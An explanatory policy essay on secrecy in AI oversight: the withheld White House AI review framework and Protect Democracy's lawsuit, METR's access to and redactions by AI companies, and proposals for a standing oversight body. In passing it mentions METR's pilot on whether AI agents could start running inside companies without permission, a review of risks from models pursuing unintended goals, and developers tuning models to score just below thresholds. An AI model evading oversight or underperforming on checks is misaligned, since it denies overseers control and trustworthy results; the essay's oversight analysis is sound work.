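The White House said in early August that its voluntary AI framework was finished, but it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Its request also covered the participating companies and the government's legal authority (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

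By mid-September the government had produced 132 pages, which revealed so little that Marcus (2026) corrected his own headline, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, to "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to a few key documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce them despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

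In a letter of 30 October, the government listed 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out the legal grounds.

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privilege for internal government advice |
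| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privilege for internal government advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

The government cited the draft order as its record of the legal authority for the framework. It claimed only that the draft was privileged, not that it was classified, and it can waive that privilege whenever it chooses. Officials could apparently publish their legal reasoning without revealing anything about the tests, much as Wyden and Udall had proposed for Section 215.

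The messages to companies show how one kind of secrecy can reinforce the other. The government said it drew the names of the trusted partners from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. Even if every company agreed to publish its list, the government could still withhold the names on national security grounds.

### How the two kinds of secrecy compare

| | Company secrets | Classified information |
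| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can end the secrecy | The company, or sometimes a court hearing a lawsuit | The agency where the information originated, the president, or Congress under its own rules |
| How long it lasts | For the term of the contract, or while the information stays secret and valuable | Until a date officials set, normally no more than 25 years away, though they can extend it |
| What an outsider can do about a refusal | Press the company, or sue if some other law gives grounds | Appeal within the government, then sue |
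| Who can become a reviewer | Anybody the company accepts | Somebody with a clearance and a need to know |

Outsiders have stronger formal rights against the government than against a company. Protect Democracy received the date and length of each withheld record and the legal grounds for withholding it, and it can ask a judge to examine the records. Anthropic gave Byrne only one explanation for all its redactions, even though he chairs a parliamentary committee. But judges usually defer to officials on national security, so a lawsuit seldom forces the release of a properly classified document, while a company can quickly decide to release what it withheld if its customers or investors want it to.

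Companies can also admit reviewers faster than governments can. Anthropic could give a foreign academic access within a week, whereas American clearances normally go only to citizens and can take months. But companies now grant access at their own discretion, under nondisclosure agreements and for one model at a time, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. A company could therefore refuse access to its next model to a reviewer who criticised the last one.

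A reviewer who disagrees with a company has some protection. METR's agreement let it tell the public that Anthropic had removed evidence and how much the removal affected the findings. Federal trade secret law also protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. SB 53 goes further for employees responsible for addressing critical safety risks by barring developers from punishing them for reporting a serious danger to state or federal authorities. That rule does not cover outside reviewers, who are not employees and depend mainly on their contracts.

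A reviewer of classified material can take a concern to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, but may face prosecution for taking it to the press. The government can also withdraw the reviewer's clearance, and courts rarely examine its reasons. PCLOB members could publish dissents, but Trump's order creates no similar body, so an official who thinks the NSA has misjudged a model has no comparable way to tell the public.

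### The case for and against classification

The strongest reason to classify the government's cyber tests is that they show what the government knows. Hickok, who criticises the order, accepts that adversaries could use the tests to work out which attacks the government can detect. Nguyen and colleagues want a small group with clearances to use intelligence about real threats to improve the tests. They also warn that an organisation with early access to every leading company's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Classification protects against foreign spies through background checks, secure buildings and criminal penalties, whereas they have little to fear from a breach-of-contract claim. A company can also waive commercial confidentiality and publish a dangerous result to advertise its model, but it could not do this if the result were classified.

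But secrecy also keeps the results from people who could use them. Many security staff who protect power grids and hospitals have no clearance, and Hickok adds that some of a model's own developers might not learn how it scored. She also doubts that foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify American AI.

The NSA has interests of its own too, because it may want to use the products whose danger it judges. It looks for software flaws both to exploit and to fix, so a model that finds them is useful to it. Three days after signing the order, Trump told the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

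Officials could classify less. For decades the government published the encryption strengths and computer speeds that triggered export controls while keeping its methods of assessment secret. De Mooy wants the same for AI, along with yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided. Nguyen, who was the NSA's chief AI officer, and his co-authors propose publishing ratings, giving findings to the developer in confidence and classifying details of dangerous capabilities. They would define these categories before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits.

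Even limited disclosure carries risks. Thieves can learn from a public rating which model is most worth stealing, and a developer may train a model to score just below a published threshold. These risks are good reasons to withhold test questions and the details of successful attacks, but much weaker reasons to withhold the number of models reviewed. It is hard to see how they could justify withholding an entire framework that companies are supposed to follow.

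Federal secrecy may also override California's disclosure rules. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a company's agreement under the framework counts as such a contract and forbids publishing part of a risk assessment, the company may be able to leave that part out of its California disclosures without explaining why. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened, because the government has not released the framework's terms.

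## Outside reviewers inside AI companies in 2026, and proposals for a standing panel

METR, a nonprofit, publishes the terms on which AI companies let it see secret material, so outsiders can follow how those terms changed during 2026. It began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, another AI safety organisation, and reported on early versions of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. By the autumn of 2026, some of its staff had nearly the same access at Anthropic as the company's own employees. METR is the closest counterpart in AI to the overseers of spy agencies and drug trials, but it works by invitation, which a company can withdraw.

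### What METR could see

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot in February and March 2026 to assess whether AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could start running inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw text the model produces while reasoning, and described how its staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, concluded that agents could plausibly have started small deployments of this kind but could not have made them highly robust.

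In August, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a contractor work on its premises for six days to investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

METR spent much longer at Anthropic, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also learned when models had become available to most employees. Those dates let METR include models that Anthropic never released.

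METR got more access than it expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on the company's records of how they performed.

On 15 October Anthropic announced a broader arrangement. 春夏冬 (2026) reported on a Japanese news site that the company gave a six-person METR team hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors have. An evaluator with that access can look for records instead of waiting for somebody to select them. David Anderson mostly could not do this when he reviewed Britain's bulk powers. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

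### Who controlled the text

| METR's report | What METR worked from | The company's control over the text | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May: pilot with four companies | Internal models and non-public information | Could redact its own information, but not veto the report | METR left out some supporting details without noting each one |
| September: tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Company data, an interview and ten working days of testing | Could review and edit METR's summary | METR approved the final text |
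| October: review of part of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal version of that report | Could veto the review or redact any of it | No redactions |
| November: AI-accelerated research | Eleven weeks of access to staff and data | Could redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Companies in the pilot could also leave silently at any time before they approved the release of any of their information. If one had, the public would not have known that a review was missing, and missing reviews can make the published ones misleading. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, not for approval, and made minor edits after they commented.

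METR had less independence in the September summary. METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and the agreed text appeared in Anthropic's document about the model. Readers would find it hard to tell which words were METR's.

Anthropic's power was greatest in October, when it could have stopped publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's argument about models that might pursue unintended goals. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented but did not alter their conclusions. METR, which had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced its new access arrangement, expected different terms in future.

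Anthropic had a veto over the October review and removed nothing, but it removed a great deal from the November review a few weeks later. The October reviewers had read one document and mainly gave their opinion of its reasoning, whereas the November team had eleven weeks' worth of confidential data that it wanted to publish. The number of redactions depends on how much secret material a reviewer tries to publish as well as on how protective the company is, so the increase doesn't show that Anthropic became more secretive.

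### What a redaction statement covers

METR puts a short statement about redactions at the top of these reports. Under its November terms, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had cut anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. It could also freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers could see what kinds of evidence were missing. Some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR said the table or a note in the text covered every cut important to its conclusions.

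Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was to avoid speeding up other AI developers. METR also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore lost more from the redactions than they would have if the evidence had all pointed the same way, because they had to rely on METR's judgment about how to weigh it.

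A clean statement also leaves room for undisclosed redactions. In the May pilot, METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgment it acknowledged was subjective. Companies removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark where.

A redaction statement may not cover evidence that the company left out of its report. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised. METR had seen some of this material in other work, and did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

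### What remained of the November findings

Enough evidence remained for METR to publish its main calculation. The calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one measure of a model's ability. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

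Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR said this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models were less tuned to these tests than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

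AP (2026) summarised the finding as development "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. METR's estimate was narrower, covering only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. Brinsa describes the estimate as the judgment of most of the METR staff involved, which suggests that it was not unanimous.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The comparison mattered because in May METR had criticized Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work. METR also thought the staff survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, questions and framing.

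By August, Anthropic had reported in the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026) that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also disclosed that Claude was writing most of the code in the company's products and other working systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

The private version, which METR was allowed to read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and that the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less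 than two".

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic writes that threshold itself and had changed it since its February report.

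Anthropic's public sentence was defensible as a statement of its best estimate, but it was misleading. Someone who read "not yet" would probably have thought a doubling was some way off, while the company considered it plausible that the doubling had already happened. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so reporting only which side of 2 the estimate fell on left out the most useful information.

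The two figures measure different things, so METR's November estimate does not prove the August sentence wrong. In August Anthropic compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI, while in November METR compared the company's current progress with its past progress, whatever the cause. If progress had doubled and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate.

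The public learned of the private wording about twelve weeks after Anthropic released its report, and only because METR had read both versions and Anthropic, which could have cut the comparison, evidently left it in. Brinsa argues that such delays matter more as development speeds up, because a model may be helping to build its successor before outsiders hear about it.

### Money and good relations

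METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it model access and free tokens, the units in which developers charge for using a model. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, so it depends much less on any one company's money than a firm that relies on audit fees does.

METR still depends on companies for access, and nobody appoints it for a fixed term. It can test models after their release without the developer's help, as it has done with Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen), but it cannot study a company's internal data that way.

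METR was unusually frank about how its reliance on good relations with AI companies affected the May pilot. This reliance was part of why it offered them the silent exit. It objected to redactions only when it thought they mattered a lot, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither firmly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stood by its conclusions, and any careful author would cut such a claim. But a reviewer that wants to be invited back may require stronger proof for criticism than for praise, and readers cannot see what it left out. One commenter on the report thought METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation.

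METR also tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on AI developers, except in official communications. An employee who thought a published assessment was too favorable would struggle to explain why in public, whereas members of PCLOB could publish their own dissents.

### Two security incidents

No company's secrets are publicly known to have leaked from METR, but it had two narrow escapes in 2026. In March a researcher put an app for controlling AI agents online, and a fault disabled its login. An attacker stole a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, according to METR (2026). METR failed to notice partly because its own tests use so much computing, and partly because the models' developer had donated the credits, so METR had no financial reason to limit usage. The researcher had no access to sensitive data.

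The second incident came closer to exposing a company's secrets. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to the most advanced models began probing METR's systems. Around the same time, METR accidentally made a database of unpublished test results readable through its public website. The database was supposed to exclude output from sensitive models, but some had been included by mistake. An independent security researcher found the fault and reported it. METR saw no sign that the attackers had also found it.

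METR had taken many precautions against leaks. Its staff refer to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", and only the people evaluating a model can read its output. METR also warns staff against confirming that it lacks access to something, since people could then work out what it does have. But the sensitive data still ended up in the wrong database. Afterwards, METR hired a security lead and moved its public website onto separate systems. It showed its account of the incidents to several AI companies before publication and made minor changes to the wording.

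### Public evidence or trusted judgment

Cotra wants evaluators to publish their evidence partly because the companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify. She thinks outside investigators should behave more like scientists, who look for ways to test whether a risk exists, and less like auditors checking a company's claims. Companies report the results of alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests.

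She also thinks that publication would help AI companies learn from each other. Their researchers already read competitors' risk reports for practical ideas about training and monitoring, but usually find too little detail to copy. Companies have tried to share such evidence privately, but legal obstacles and rivalry made this very difficult. Publication would also bring in scientists outside the AI companies. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everybody else, but gain much less from faster development than the companies' employees would.

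The argument for confidential review is that METR would probably have seen much less if it had insisted on publishing everything. Anthropic says outsiders should examine in depth what it cannot publish. The November assessment gives this some support, because it gave the public two things they would not have had without METR's inside access: a numerical estimate with a wide range, and a correction to the impression left by the August report.

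Cotra and Anthropic disagree less than this suggests, since she accepts that companies will redact some intellectual property and Anthropic says it wants evaluators to share evidence. But the same fact can be both safety evidence and a trade secret. Describing how a company monitors its agents for misbehaviour would help competitors become safer, whereas describing how AI doubled the company's research speed would show the public how urgent the risk is but might also show competitors how to go faster. Cotra wants companies to share evidence with each other, and Anthropic is trying to prevent that for this second kind of evidence.

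A second team could check some of METR's judgments without publishing the secret material, and Brinsa's article discusses an audit of this kind. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers, but agreement between two teams working separately would be more convincing than either team's conclusion alone, especially where METR found the evidence ambiguous. The second team would need to choose its own methods, and Anthropic would have to give another outside group access to its most sensitive data.

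### Proposals for a standing body

METR's pilot report recommended periodic outside assessments across the industry, with clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A pledge like this doesn't give any particular evaluator the right to enter a company. The proposals below would make oversight more permanent or more consistent, though they serve different purposes.

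| Proposal | What it could see | What it could publish | What it could compel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board for national security AI, modelled on PCLOB | Agencies' classified records | Public reports and dissents, after declassification review | Little directly: PCLOB can request agency records but cannot issue subpoenas |
| Graded audits | More at each level, from selected company information to continuous checks | An opinion that states its level of assurance | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires the audit |
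| Industry-funded regulator, modelled on FINRA | Members' internal records | Rules and disciplinary decisions, while routine inspections stay mostly private | Records and testimony from members, backed by fines or expulsion |

In 2024 Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center and Patrick Toomey of the ACLU proposed PCLOB as a model for overseeing national security agencies' use of AI. Such a board would need a wider remit than PCLOB's, which covers only counterterrorism. If Congress included the NSA's classified tests of AI models in that remit, the board could check the results and tell the public how many models officials had reviewed.

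The board's access to an agency's files would not give it the power to inspect an AI company. It would share PCLOB's main weakness if a president could dismiss enough members to leave it without a quorum. Congress could let the remaining members keep publishing, but after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it would be harder to protect them from dismissal.

If audits were graded, readers would know how thorough each one was. Brundage and colleagues, who proposed the four AI Assurance Levels, recommended that frontier developers start at the lowest and that the most advanced aim for the next in the near term. The lowest level involves a time-limited audit of particular systems, while at the highest, auditors would check continuously and in ways that a deceptive company could not defeat. METR's November assessment fell well short of the highest level because it relied on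 Anthropic's records and the company could refuse requests. Publishing the level would make this limit obvious even to people who read only the conclusion, much as accountants do by distinguishing limited from reasonable assurance. But it would not give auditors the power to demand documents, and a company could choose an easy audit unless a law, an insurer or a large customer required a harder one.

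An industry-funded regulator could demand documents from its members, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does from American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private body funded mainly by the firms' fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it and approves its rules. A firm cannot avoid an inspection by hiring a more lenient inspector, and one that refuses to hand over records can lose its membership and, with it, most of its business.

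An AI version of FINRA could pay specialists well and keep trade secrets within one organisation, without letting each company choose its own reviewer. Few of the more than 3,000 firms FINRA oversees can put much pressure on it alone, but a regulator for the most advanced AI might have only five or six members, each paying a large share of its budget. If membership were voluntary, a single company could severely weaken the regulator by leaving, so Congress would probably have to make membership a condition of releasing a frontier model.
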